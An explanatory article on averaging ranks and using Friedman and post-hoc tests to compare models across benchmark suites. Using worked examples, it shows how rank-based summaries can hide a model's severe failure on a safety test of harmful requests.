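# Average ranks and Friedman tests across benchmark suites, and whether they hide safety failures in AI models

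## Why average ranks instead of scores?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. Since each benchmark covers only a narrow skill, they usually run the same models on a set of benchmarks, called a benchmark suite. The obvious way to decide which model is best overall is to average each model's scores. Another way is to rank the models on each benchmark, with 1 for the best, and average the ranks. The Friedman test, which dates from 1937, checks whether the average ranks differ by more than they would by chance if all the models were equivalent.

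Pairing average ranks with the Friedman test became standard in machine learning after Janez Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). Classifiers are programs that sort cases into classes, such as tumours into malignant and benign. Demšar did not invent the approach. As far as he knew, a 1994 study of document retrieval was the first to compare classifiers with tests of this kind, and two other researchers had averaged ranks in 2000 without testing the differences. He provided an argument for the method and a procedure for using it. People now apply close relatives of that procedure to language models, whose benchmark suites may include tests of whether a model will help with a cyberattack. An average rank reflects a model's position on every test but not how well it did, so a model could in principle rank first overall while badly failing one of those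 safety tests. The table of results most easily shows why anyone would want such a summary.

### From a score matrix to a ranking

The score matrix has one row for each of k models and one column for each of N benchmarks. In practice, some scores are often missing. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper behind Stanford's HELM suite, found that earlier work had evaluated the average model on only 17.9 per cent of HELM's core tests, and that some prominent models had no test in common. Their own runs raised the figure to 96 per cent. Ranking needs this kind of coverage because a model's rank on a benchmark means little if half its rivals have no score there.

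Even a full matrix mixes units. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm behind Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave that model, at one setting, 61 points on an index of intelligence, 28.0 per cent on a test of visual reasoning and 1700 Elo on another test (Elo is the rating system of chess, which turns wins and losses into points). The same article put the cost at $6.44 per task and the time at about 21 minutes. Nobody would add these numbers up. Here is a smaller case, with three invented models:

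| Model | Quiz (% correct) | Coding contest (Elo) | Time per task (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1500 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 1560 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 1600 | 40 |

High numbers are good in the first two columns and bad in the third, so the minutes get a minus sign before averaging. Model A's average score is (90 + 1500 − 20)/3 = 523.3. A ranks first on the quiz, third in the contest and first on time, so its average rank is (1 + 3 + 1)/3 = 1.67. The mean win rate is the share of the other models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. A beats both rivals on the quiz, neither in the contest and both on time, so its mean win rate is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The Borda count, a voting rule from eighteenth-century France, gives a model k − 1 points for first place on a benchmark, one fewer for each place below it and none for last, then adds up the points over the benchmarks.

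| Model | Average score, time in minutes | Average score, time in seconds | Average rank | Mean win rate | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 523.3 | 130.0 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 4 |
| B | 536.7 | −53.3 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 3 |
| C | 543.3 | −243.3 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2 |

C wins on average score, almost entirely because Elo ratings are large numbers. Converting the times from minutes to seconds reverses the order, although no model has changed. The three columns on the right stay the same, because 20 minutes is faster than 30 in any unit.

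Those three columns also agree with each other, and they have to. A model in place r on a benchmark beats k − r of its k − 1 rivals there, so its win rate on that benchmark is (k − r)/(k − 1). Averaging over the benchmarks gives, as long as there are no ties,

mean win rate = (k − average rank)/(k − 1).

For model A this is (3 − 1.67)/2 = 0.67, as in the table. The Borda count is N × (k − average rank), which is the same quantity on another scale. All three rules therefore order the models identically, so a mean win rate or a Borda count conceals anything an average rank can conceal. This matters in practice because different benchmarks use different rules. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that the MTEB leaderboard uses the Borda count directly, while many other benchmarks, including HELM, use mean win rate.

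The identity depends on how ties are counted. In *fev-bench*, a suite of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) count a tie as half a win for each side and give tied models the average of the places they share. They prove that the identity then still holds exactly, and show that Elo ratings also produce the same order when no results are missing. Other definitions break the identity. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting a model's stated confidence, counts only outright wins. Demšar's worked example shows the difference. It compares four variants of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 data sets. The measure is AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a data set about mushrooms, all four variants scored 1.000. Each gets rank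 2.5 there, and its win rate is one half if ties count as half-wins but zero if only outright wins count.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) distinguish cardinal benchmarks, which combine scores across tasks, from ordinal benchmarks, which combine only rankings. An ordinal benchmark treats each task as a voter and each model as a candidate.

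### Demšar's case against averaging scores

Demšar had two objections to averaging scores. The first was that scores on different data sets may not be commensurable, meaning that equal differences may not mean the same thing. Elo points and minutes are obviously not commensurable, but Demšar worried that even scores of the same kind might not be. He quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Webb, who wrote in 2000 that "it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable". Demšar concludes that if results on different data sets are not comparable, their averages are meaningless.

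In his own data, for example, tuning one setting of C4.5 raised its AUC from 0.954 to 0.971 on a set of breast cancer cases from Wisconsin, and from 0.628 to 0.661 on another data set. The second gain is about twice the first in plain AUC, but as a share of the distance left to a perfect score, the first is about four times the second (37 per cent against 9). Averaging AUC across data sets assumes, without argument, that plain AUC is the right scale for all of them.

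One way to try to make scores comparable across data sets is to use ratios. Webb divided one classifier's score by the other's on each data set and took the geometric mean of the ratios, which removes the unit. Demšar objected that this is essentially the same as averaging the logarithms of the scores, and called its usefulness "rather questionable". Shchur and colleagues still use a similar method, dividing each model's forecasting error by that of a simple baseline and taking the geometric mean. An attraction of this method is that halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. But it assumes that halving the error is worth the same on every task. *fev-bench* includes forecasts of both wind power and hospital admissions, and people who run hospitals may not accept twice the error on admissions in exchange for half the error on wind power.

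The second objection is that outliers can distort an average. An excellent result on one data set can make up for poor results elsewhere, and "a total failure on one domain" can outweigh fair results on most of the others. Demšar thought this was usually undesirable, since in general "we probably prefer classifiers that behave well on as many problems as possible". Ranks limit the effect of outliers because a model can do no worse than last place on any benchmark, and last place counts the same however far behind the model is. If model A's contest rating fell from 1500 to 300, its average rank would still be 1.67.

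Average ranks were chosen partly because they make a single failure count for less. This made sense for a researcher in 2006. Someone who proposes a new learning algorithm wants to know whether it tends to be better across the range of problems that people bring to it, and one odd data set should not decide that. But it is a problem if the odd data set is the one that measures whether the model is dangerous.

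Demšar wrote that averaging scores may be reasonable if the problems are related, such as databases on one disease from several institutions. He also allowed that there "may be situations" in which one wants a single excellent or terrible result to decide the comparison. He did not list them, and safety was not his subject, but his paper does not rule out averaging in general.

Demšar also surveyed five years of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning. He found that at most a tenth of the relevant papers in any year compared classifiers by their average over data sets, and inferred that the field generally found such averages meaningless. That argument no longer holds, since *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes the plain mean as the prevailing approach. Demšar's other two objections don't depend on what the field does, and *Beyond Arrow* repeats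 both of them, that the mean presupposes a meaningful scale of differences and that a few outlying tasks can dominate it.

People who build benchmarks still average ranks for almost the same reasons given in 2006. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) tests image models with several incompatible measures, some where higher is better and some where lower is. It averages ranks to avoid mixing the scales and to keep any single data set or measure from dominating the result.

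Choosing average ranks over average scores matters more in some cases than in others. In Demšar's C4.5 example, the four variants have average ranks of 1.964, 2.000, 2.893 and 3.143. Demšar rejects averaging scores, but the mean AUCs calculated from the same table, 0.827, 0.820, 0.809 and 0.805, put the variants in the same order.

### What the ranks leave out

Averaging ranks, much like averaging scores, deals with incommensurable scales by making an arbitrary assumption, in this case that one place is worth the same on every benchmark. *Beyond Arrow* gives an example from HELM's results on formal logic questions. GPT-4 answered 65 per cent correctly, Qwen1.5 49 per cent and GPT-3.5 40 per cent. On speed the order was Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds), GPT-3.5 (0.41) and GPT-4 (0.49), and on brevity of output it was GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. Each model comes first once, second once and third once, so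 all three have an average rank of 2. This treats a lead of 16 percentage points in accuracy as equal to a lead of 0.09 seconds in speed, although anyone who needs correct answers would prefer GPT-4.

Ranks also discard the size of every difference, a drawback that *InstructEval* (2023) raises against HELM's win rates. *fev-bench*, by Shchur and colleagues, reports both a win rate and an error-based score for 21 forecasting methods. On probabilistic forecasts, AutoETS, an automated version of a classical statistical method, had a mean win rate of 33.0 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent for LightGBM, a machine-learning method, and 19.6 per cent for the simple baseline. Someone reading only the win rates would have picked AutoETS over LightGBM. But by geometric mean, AutoETS's errors were about 27 per cent larger than the baseline's, while LightGBM's were 21 per cent smaller. Three AutoETS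 runs hit the time limit, but they were given the baseline's score, so they cannot explain the gap. AutoETS probably did slightly better than the baseline most of the time and much worse occasionally, though two averages cannot prove this.

*CalArena* interprets the win rate as an estimate of the probability that a method beats another randomly chosen method on a new experiment. That probability is still useful to know, but it doesn't measure how bad the losses are.

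There is a more ambitious way to get a common scale, which is to estimate one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and supposed that

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the resulting order broadly matched what users of the models would expect. The price is the assumption that one number can capture a model's capabilities, which they say outright is not true. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. For safety the assumption is harder still to accept. Whether a model refuses to help a poisoner depends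 on training aimed at refusal as well as on general ability, so a single capability number is a poor guide to it.

### Which model is better, and is it acceptable?

A task is safety-relevant if a bad result on it means possible harm. The clearest cases are tests built to measure safety, such as the one described in AIMS's *HarmBench*. Its 400 items include requests for help with cybercrime, misinformation and hurting people by chemical or biological means. A model should refuse them, and a separate classifier labels each reply as safe or unsafe. HELM measures toxic language on its core tests and has separate tests of whether models will generate disinformation. A benchmark's label is only a rough guide to whether it is safety-relevant, because that also depends on how the model is used. A quiz about drug doses tests knowledge, but wrong answers could cause harm if the model is connected to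 a pharmacy.

Safety tests are less standardized than capability tests. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. If a score matrix has a safety column at all, other matrices may well lack that column.

A safety column in the matrix raises two questions that are easy to confuse: which models are better, and which are acceptable. Ranks address only the first. They show how the models compare, but all of the models could be acceptable, or none. If three models comply with 60, 70 and 80 per cent of dangerous requests, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. Three others that comply with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent get the same ranks, so no calculation from the ranks alone can distinguish the two groups. Judging acceptability requires the score itself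 and a pass mark, a fixed level that a model must reach whatever the others do.

Ranking can also make a harmless difference look large. Liang and colleagues found that toxicity on the core tests was low on average and similar across models. Ranking their 30 models by that toxicity would still put one first and one thirtieth, unless there were ties.

Demšar wanted only to decide whether algorithms differ significantly and, if so, which ones. For that purpose, he could reasonably say that average ranks "provide a fair comparison". But his table also shows that an algorithm can rank first with a poor score. On one of its two breast cancer data sets, plain C4.5 took first place with an AUC of 0.599, not far above guessing. The variant with the best average rank over all 14 data sets came last there, with 0.569.

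## How do the Friedman test and Demšar's procedure work?

The four versions of C4.5 in Demšar's example have average ranks of 1.964, 2.000, 2.893 and 3.143. Fourteen other data sets would have produced somewhat different averages, so the gaps may reflect only his choice of data sets. Statisticians judge this with a significance test. They assume a null hypothesis, here that the four versions are equivalent, and calculate the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as the observed ones. By convention, they reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

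When two models are equivalent, the convention allows a test to give a false alarm one time in twenty. The probability of at least one false alarm in a set of comparisons, called the family-wise error, grows with the number of pairs tested. Demšar describes researchers who compare seven algorithms by running all 21 pairwise tests and listing the significant ones. If all seven were equivalent and the tests were independent, the family-wise error would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66 per cent. To control it, Demšar recommends first testing all the models together with the Friedman test. If that result is significant, and only then, a post-hoc test with stricter thresholds is used to find the pairs that differ.

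The sample size at every step is the number of data sets, so a suite of five benchmarks has a sample size of five, even if each benchmark contains a million questions. Demšar also assumes that each score is a reliable estimate, and the procedure does not use how much the score would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

### One test for all the models

C4.5 has two settings that matter here. One, m, is the smallest number of examples that the program allows in a leaf of its decision tree, and the other, cf, controls how heavily it prunes the tree. Demšar compared plain C4.5 with versions that tune m, cf or both. He ranked the four versions on each data set separately, averaging the places of tied versions. The table shows four of his 14 data sets, with AUC first and rank in brackets:

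| Version | Adult (sample) | Breast cancer | Iris | Mushroom | Average rank, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 0.763 (4) | 0.599 (1) | 0.936 (1) | 1.000 (2.5) | **3.143** |
| C4.5+m | 0.768 (3) | 0.591 (2) | 0.931 (2.5) | 1.000 (2.5) | **2.000** |
| C4.5+cf | 0.771 (2) | 0.590 (3) | 0.916 (4) | 1.000 (2.5) | **2.893** |
| C4.5+m+cf | 0.798 (1) | 0.569 (4) | 0.931 (2.5) | 1.000 (2.5) | **1.964** |

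If the four versions were equivalent, all 24 possible orders would be equally likely on every data set, and each average rank would tend towards 2.5, the middle of the range from 1 to 4. Friedman's statistic measures how far the average ranks lie from the middle. Writing R_j for the average rank of model j, with k models and N data sets,

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [ΣR_j² − k(k + 1)²/4].

The expression in square brackets equals the sum of the squared distances between the average ranks and the middle rank. In the example, the distances are 0.643, 0.500, 0.393 and 0.536, and their squares add up to 1.105. The factor in front is 12 × 14/(4 × 5) = 8.4, so χ² = 9.28.

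If the null hypothesis is true and there are enough models and data sets, this statistic approximately follows the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Its average is then k − 1, or 3 in the example, and the probability of a value of 9.28 or more is about 0.026. Statistical software often gives a slightly larger value because it adjusts the formula for ties, and the usual adjustment gives 10.23 in the example.

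In 1980 Iman and Davenport showed that the chi-square version is too conservative, which means that it rejects the null hypothesis less often than the 5 per cent rule allows. Their correction is

F = (N − 1)χ²/(N(k − 1) − χ²),

which statisticians compare with the F distribution with k − 1 and (k − 1)(N − 1) degrees of freedom. In the example F = 13 × 9.28/(42 − 9.28) = 3.69. The critical value for 3 and 39 degrees of freedom is 2.85, so Demšar rejects the hypothesis that the four versions are equivalent. His own rule of thumb for the chi-square approximation asks for more than ten data sets and more than five algorithms, and his example has only four algorithms. For smaller comparisons he points to tables of exact critical values.

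The 42 in the denominator is N(k − 1), the largest value χ² can take, which occurs when the models rank in the same order on every data set. Dividing χ² by it gives Kendall's W, which runs from 0, when the rankings show no agreement across data sets, to 1, when they are identical. For C4.5, W = 9.28/42 = 0.22, which is weak agreement.

The corrected statistic F equals (N − 1)W/(1 − W), so for a given W it grows with the number of data sets. With the same W of 0.22, five data sets would give F = 1.13, which is far from significant, and 100 would give F = 28. A significant Friedman test can therefore come from strong agreement among a few benchmarks or from weak agreement among many. Neither F nor W depends on how many points separate the models.

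### Which pairs differ?

Rejecting the null hypothesis establishes only that some of the versions differ. To find which ones, Demšar uses the Nemenyi test, which compares every model with every other. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q·√(k(k + 1)/6N).

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two average ranks. On one data set, the difference between the ranks of two equivalent models has a variance of k(k + 1)/6, and averaging over N data sets divides the variance by N. For the C4.5 example, the standard error is √(20/84) = 0.488. The multiplier q comes from a table. At the 5 per cent level, it rises from 1.960 for two models to 3.164 for ten, because it allows for the difference between the best and the worst of k equivalent models, which tends to grow as models are added.

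For four models q is 2.569, so CD = 2.569 × 0.488 = 1.25. The largest gap in the example, between plain C4.5 and the version with both settings tuned, is 3.143 − 1.964 = 1.179. This is below CD, so no pair differs significantly under the Nemenyi test, even though the Friedman test shows that the versions differ. Demšar attributes such cases to the post-hoc test's lower power (its lower chance of detecting a real difference) and says they were rare in his experiments. If 16 data sets had produced the same average ranks, CD would have been 1.17 and the largest gap would have been significant.

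Raising the significance level to 10 per cent lowers CD to 1.12. Plain C4.5 is then significantly worse than both C4.5+m, with a gap of 1.143 in average rank, and C4.5+m+cf. C4.5+cf ranks between plain C4.5 and those two, and does not differ significantly from any of them.

Demšar introduced the critical difference diagram to present such results. It places each model on a line according to its average rank, with the best on the right in his version, and a bar above the line shows the length of one CD. Horizontal bars connect groups of models that do not differ significantly, which is not evidence that the models are equally good. At the 10 per cent level, one bar connects C4.5 with C4.5+cf, and another connects C4.5+cf with the two better versions. Demšar says that the data are insufficient to place C4.5+cf in either group, and that concluding it belongs to both would be "a statistical nonsense",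 since one algorithm cannot come from two different populations.

### Comparing everything with one control

Comparing every pair of four models takes six tests, and each extra test requires a stricter threshold, which makes real differences harder to detect. Someone who only wants to know whether tuning improves on plain C4.5 can use plain C4.5 as the control and run three tests. Demšar presents this as a different hypothesis, which the researcher must choose before collecting the data. Choosing it after seeing which gaps are largest would invalidate the correction.

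The simplest correction, the Bonferroni–Dunn test, divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of comparisons. This is equivalent to using a smaller q, here 2.394, to calculate the critical difference, which Demšar gives as 1.16. C4.5+m+cf beats plain C4.5 by more than that (1.179), while the differences for C4.5+m (1.143) and C4.5+cf (0.250) are slightly and far below it, respectively.

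Holm's correction is less strict and needs no extra assumptions. For each comparison, the researcher divides the gap by the standard error to get z, looks up the p-value of z in the normal distribution, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/3. If it is, the next must be below 0.05/2, and if that is too, the last must be below 0.05. The researcher stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold and treats that comparison and any remaining ones as not significant.

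| Version compared with plain C4.5 | Gap | z | p-value | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5+m+cf | 1.179 | 2.416 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| C4.5+m | 1.143 | 2.342 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| C4.5+cf | 0.250 | 0.512 | 0.607 | 0.050 |

The thresholds can relax without raising the family-wise error, which is the probability of at least one false alarm. Suppose the researcher has correctly rejected one of three hypotheses. At most two true null hypotheses remain, so the thresholds only need to account for two possible false alarms. If the rejection was a mistake, a false alarm has already happened, and further ones do not affect the family-wise error.

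Holm's correction thus shows that tuning m helps, with or without cf, but detects no benefit from tuning cf alone. On the same average ranks and at the same 5 per cent level, the Nemenyi test gives no significant differences, Bonferroni–Dunn gives one and Holm gives two. A report that counts "significant differences" is hard to interpret unless it names the post-hoc test and the comparisons planned in advance. The choice of competing models also matters, because a model's average rank depends on it.

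### How much of a difference do the two-model tests keep?

Simpler tests are available for comparing only two models, and they differ in how much they use the size of each difference in score. The paired t-test uses the full size, checking whether the average difference is far enough from zero. Demšar's objections to averaging scores also apply to this test. With fewer than about 30 data sets, it also relies on the differences being normally distributed, which is hard to check in a small sample.

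The sign test counts only the data sets on which each model wins. If the models are equivalent, the count behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a fair coin. C4.5+m beats plain C4.5 on ten data sets, loses on two and ties on two. Demšar splits the ties, giving 11 wins out of 14, and calls this significant at the 5 per cent level. However, his table of critical values matches a normal approximation, and the exact two-sided probability is 0.057, just above the threshold. Dropping the ties instead leaves ten wins out of 12 and an exact probability of 0.039, so whether the exact test finds a significant difference depends on how the ties are treated.

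Some researchers count a win only if the difference on that data set is statistically significant. Demšar argues against this with an example in which algorithm A beats B on all 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. Chance might explain any one of these wins, but it is very unlikely to explain all of them.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test falls between these two. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks of the gains and of the losses separately. In the C4.5 comparison the smallest non-zero differences are 0.005, and the largest, a gain of 0.063 on lymphography, gets rank 14. The gains add up to 93 and the losses to 12, with the ties shared equally. For 14 data sets the result is significant if the smaller sum, T, is 21 or less, so C4.5+m is significantly better. For more than about 25 data sets, researchers use the approximation

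z = (T − N(N + 1)/4)/√(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24)

and reject the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level if z is below −1.96.

The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, then discards the sizes themselves. Suppose that C4.5+m had scored 0.100 on the breast cancer data set instead of 0.591, far worse than guessing. Its loss there would grow from 0.008 to 0.499 and become the largest difference in the table. The rank sum for its losses would rise from 12 to 19, still below the critical value of 21, so C4.5+m would still count as significantly better. The sign test result would not change either. However, the mean AUC of C4.5+m would fall to 0.785, below the 0.805 of plain C4.5.

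The order of the differences also depends on the scale. A gain that is larger in plain AUC can be smaller as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, as in the earlier example of tuning C4.5. Demšar acknowledges that the Wilcoxon test assumes commensurable differences, "but only qualitatively". The sign test doesn't need that assumption because it doesn't use the size of the differences.

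The Friedman test is closely related to the sign test. With two models, its χ² reduces to (wins − losses)²/N, with ties split evenly, which is the square of the z that the sign test uses in large samples. Demšar considered the sign test too weak to be generally useful for comparing two classifiers, and recommended Wilcoxon for two and Friedman for more. He repeatedly drew ten data sets from a collection of forty and counted how often each test rejected the null hypothesis. Wilcoxon rejected it more often than the t-test in almost all cases. Friedman rejected it more often than analysis of variance, the standard test based on scores, when the algorithms were similar. But he did not know which rejections were correct, and he wrote that the correct answer is not well defined because it depends on the kind of difference one wants to measure.

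### Later advice

García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, advised researchers not to use the Nemenyi test, because it misses many obvious differences. They compared five classifiers on 30 data sets and applied four corrections to the same p-values. Of the ten pairwise hypotheses of equivalence, Nemenyi's correction rejected four, Holm's five, Shaffer's six, and Bergmann and Hommel's eight.

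The two strongest corrections ignore combinations of true and false hypotheses that are logically impossible. For example, if A and B differ, C cannot be equivalent to both. Shaffer's method relaxes Holm's thresholds accordingly. Bergmann and Hommel's method checks every combination that is logically possible, which takes a lot of computing when there are many models. García and Herrera strongly encouraged using Shaffer's method and kept Bergmann and Hommel's for cases where the differences are small. They also urged researchers to publish adjusted p-values, which already include the correction, so that readers can apply any threshold.

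The three alternatives to Nemenyi would not have found a significant difference in the all-pairs comparison of C4.5 either. All three first require the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.05/6, or 0.008, and in that example it is 0.016.

*Time for a Change* (2016), by Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, including Demšar, makes a more basic criticism and calls for machine learning to abandon such tests altogether. It argues that researchers want to know how probable it is that one model is better, given the results, whereas a p-value is the probability of results at least this extreme if the models were equal. Two different classifiers are practically never exactly equal, so enough data will make almost any difference significant. On one data set about hepatitis, the difference between two classifiers had p = 0.077 with 15 of the test results and p = 0.048 with all 100, although the gap in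 accuracy was under one percentage point throughout.

Benavoli and colleagues propose setting a region of practical equivalence, such as accuracy differences of up to one percentage point. Their simplest Bayesian test, a version of the sign test, counts the data sets on which A is better by more than this margin, those on which B is better by more than the margin, and those on which the difference falls within it. The test combines these counts with a weak prior assumption to give the probabilities that A is better, that B is better, and that the two are practically equivalent. Their version of the signed-rank test applies the same margin to pairs of data sets.

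Switching to a Bayesian test can reverse the conclusion. Benavoli and colleagues compared J48, an implementation of C4.5, with a slightly modified version on 54 data sets. The Wilcoxon test found a highly significant difference, with a p-value of 0.000 to three decimals. The Bayesian signed-rank test gave a probability of 1.000 that the two were practically equivalent. An ordinary test can never show equivalence, because failing to reject the null hypothesis is not evidence for it.

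C4.5+m's advantage looks more modest when the same counting is applied to Demšar's table with a margin of 0.01 AUC. It beats plain C4.5 by more than the margin on six data sets, stays within the margin on eight and never loses by more than the margin. The Bayesian sign test takes account of size only by checking whether a difference exceeds the margin, so a loss of 0.02 and a loss of 0.5 would each count as one loss.

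### The procedure in 2026

People still use the 2006 procedure almost unchanged. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) uses 101 data sets to compare models that predict numerical values from tables. The researchers first average each model's five test runs on a data set, because counting correlated runs as separate evidence would inflate the sample size. They then use Autorank, a software library that runs the Friedman test followed, in this setting, by the Nemenyi test, and publish the results as critical difference diagrams. On one of their main measures, the two leading models had average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73.

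Ranks discard the size of the differences between models, so Landsgesell and colleagues also calculate a second ranking that takes it into account. They express each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average model on that data set, then average these values across data sets. The two rankings had a mean correlation of about 0.97 across measures, so ignoring the size of the differences had little effect on the overall order in that suite, although a few models could still have changed position.

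*MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (Srivastava, Dag and colleagues, November 2026) uses more of Demšar's methods. It tests whether small trainable add-ons, called adapters, improve the language model Llama 3.1 8B in languages other than English. The study compares seven adapted versions with the original on four benchmarks, after training on 96 languages and again after training on 200. Within each benchmark, each language counts as one of Demšar's data sets, so the researchers rank the eight systems in each language and run a Friedman test. They then run Wilcoxon tests on all 28 pairs of systems, with Holm's correction. Each Wilcoxon test stays within one benchmark, so it doesn't compare accuracy points across different kinds of task.

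Srivastava and colleagues also report Kendall's W, and their preliminary comparison of six adapter sizes shows why it is useful. On SIB-200, a test of sorting texts by topic, the Friedman test was significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.018, but W was only 0.05. Adapter size made a detectable difference, but the individual cases hardly agreed on which size was best. On FLORES, which measures how well a model predicts reference translations, the result was also significant, but W was 0.63, which is much closer to a consistent order.

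Average position shows where a system places "rather than by how much", so Srivastava and colleagues add median differences and the rank-biserial effect size. This effect size is the Wilcoxon rank sum for gains minus the rank sum for losses, divided by their total, so it runs from −1 to +1. For C4.5+m against plain C4.5, it would be (93 − 12)/105 = 0.77. Because it still uses ranks, it captures how consistently a system gains or loses, and only the median difference shows by how much. After training on 200 languages, one adapted version had an effect size of −0.98 against the original model on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, with a median loss of 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. Another had an effect size of −0.99 on SIB-200, with a median loss of 13.2 points.

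The p-values, several of which are below 10⁻⁵⁰, should be read with some caution. The Friedman test assumes independent rows, but the languages in FLORES share parallel texts, and the study counts translation into and out of a language as separate cases. Errors in one row may therefore recur in others. Srivastava and colleagues also trained each version only once, and they say their tests describe consistency across evaluation cases, not across repeated training.

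The overall ranking hides a loss that appears when the benchmarks are tested separately. After training on 200 languages, a version called HydraLoRA had the best overall average rank, 3.45 against 4.24 for the original model. But on Belebele, HydraLoRA was significantly worse than the original, with a median loss of 2.3 percentage points. Every other adapted version was also significantly worse than the original on Belebele.

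## How can a model rank first and still fail badly on one task?

HydraLoRA lost by a small margin on Belebele, but a much larger margin could have left its average rank unchanged, because a model already in last place on a benchmark cannot rank any lower.

### The most that one benchmark can cost

With k models and N benchmarks, a model's rank on each benchmark lies between 1 and k and has a weight of 1/N in its average rank. Falling from first place to last on one benchmark therefore raises the average rank by (k − 1)/N, which is the most a single result can change it. With four models and ten benchmarks, this maximum is 0.3 places. With 30 models it is 2.9 places, but on a scale from 1 to 30. The mean win rate always runs from 0 to 1, so one benchmark can change it by at most 1/N, however many models there are.

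A model that comes first on most benchmarks and last on a fraction f of them has an average rank of

(1 − f) × 1 + f × k = 1 + f(k − 1).

If a model comes last among k models on a fraction f of the benchmarks and first on the rest, its average rank is 1 + f(k − 1). The strongest possible rival comes second wherever this model is first, and first wherever it is last, so the rival's average rank is 2(1 − f) + f = 2 − f. The model is certain to rank first overall if 1 + f(k − 1) is less than 2 − f, which simplifies to f < 1/k. For example, among four models, one that comes last on a fifth of the benchmarks and first on the rest will still rank first overall.

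With 30 models, the guarantee covers failures on less than a thirtieth of the benchmarks. But it assumes a perfectly consistent runner-up, and usually different rivals do well on different benchmarks. If the rivals all have the same average rank, the model stays first as long as its own average is better than the middle rank, (k + 1)/2. It can then be last on just under half of the benchmarks.

### A model that answers 80 per cent of harmful requests

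Here is an invented suite of nine capability tests and one safety test. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model gets the same score on all nine capability tests.

| Model | Each capability test (% correct) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Average rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 20 | 1.3 | 74.9 |
| B | 80 | 99 | 1.9 | 81.9 |
| C | 79 | 98 | 2.9 | 80.9 |
| D | 78 | 97 | 3.9 | 79.9 |

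Model A is slightly better than its rivals at everything except refusing harmful requests, where it is far worse. It ranks first on nine tasks and last on one, so its average rank is (9 + 4)/10 = 1.3, the best of the four models. That average would be the same whether A refused 96 per cent of harmful requests or none.

The Friedman test does not reveal that A answers four harmful requests out of five. Its χ² is 23.52, far above the 7.81 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level, so the models differ. The critical difference for the Nemenyi test is 1.48. A leads C by 1.6 and D by 2.6, so it ranks significantly better than both, although C and D refuse nearly all harmful requests. The gap of 0.6 between A and B is not significant. A critical difference diagram would show A in the best position, with a bar connecting it to B, but would not show A's failure on harmful requests.

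When A is compared with B alone, A is significantly better by the sign test but not by the Wilcoxon test. A wins on nine benchmarks out of ten, which is the number Demšar lists as significant for the sign test. In the Wilcoxon test, A's nine one-point gains share the average rank of 5, for a total of 45, and its 79-point loss gets rank 10. The smaller sum is therefore 10, but with ten benchmarks it would have to be 8 or less for the difference to be significant.

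That protection is weak. The largest difference gets rank 10 whether it is 79 points or 2, so the Wilcoxon result would have been the same if A had refused 97 per cent of harmful requests. The protection also disappears in a slightly larger suite. When a model's only loss is also the largest difference, the smaller rank sum equals the number of benchmarks, but the critical value grows faster than the number of benchmarks. With 12 benchmarks, the rank sum is 12 and the critical value is 13. If A beat B by one point on each of eleven capability tests, A would therefore be significantly better under the Wilcoxon test, however badly it did on the safety test.

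The average score puts A last, seven points behind B. Demšar disliked how sensitive averages are to outliers, but that sensitivity is useful here because A's failure is the most important fact in the table.

Gaps this large occur between real models. The US standards agency NIST tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. The model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for US reference models. This gap of 86 percentage points is larger than the one in the invented example, but it does not show that a model with such weak safeguards has ever ranked first.

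### Small gaps disappear in the average too

A's failure shows up in the average score only because it is so large. A leads B by one point on each of nine capability tests, so it has the higher average whenever its refusal rate is less than nine points below B's. If B refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests, A can answer almost one in ten and still have the higher average. If A led by nine points on each capability test instead, it would have the higher average even if it refused only 20 per cent of harmful requests.

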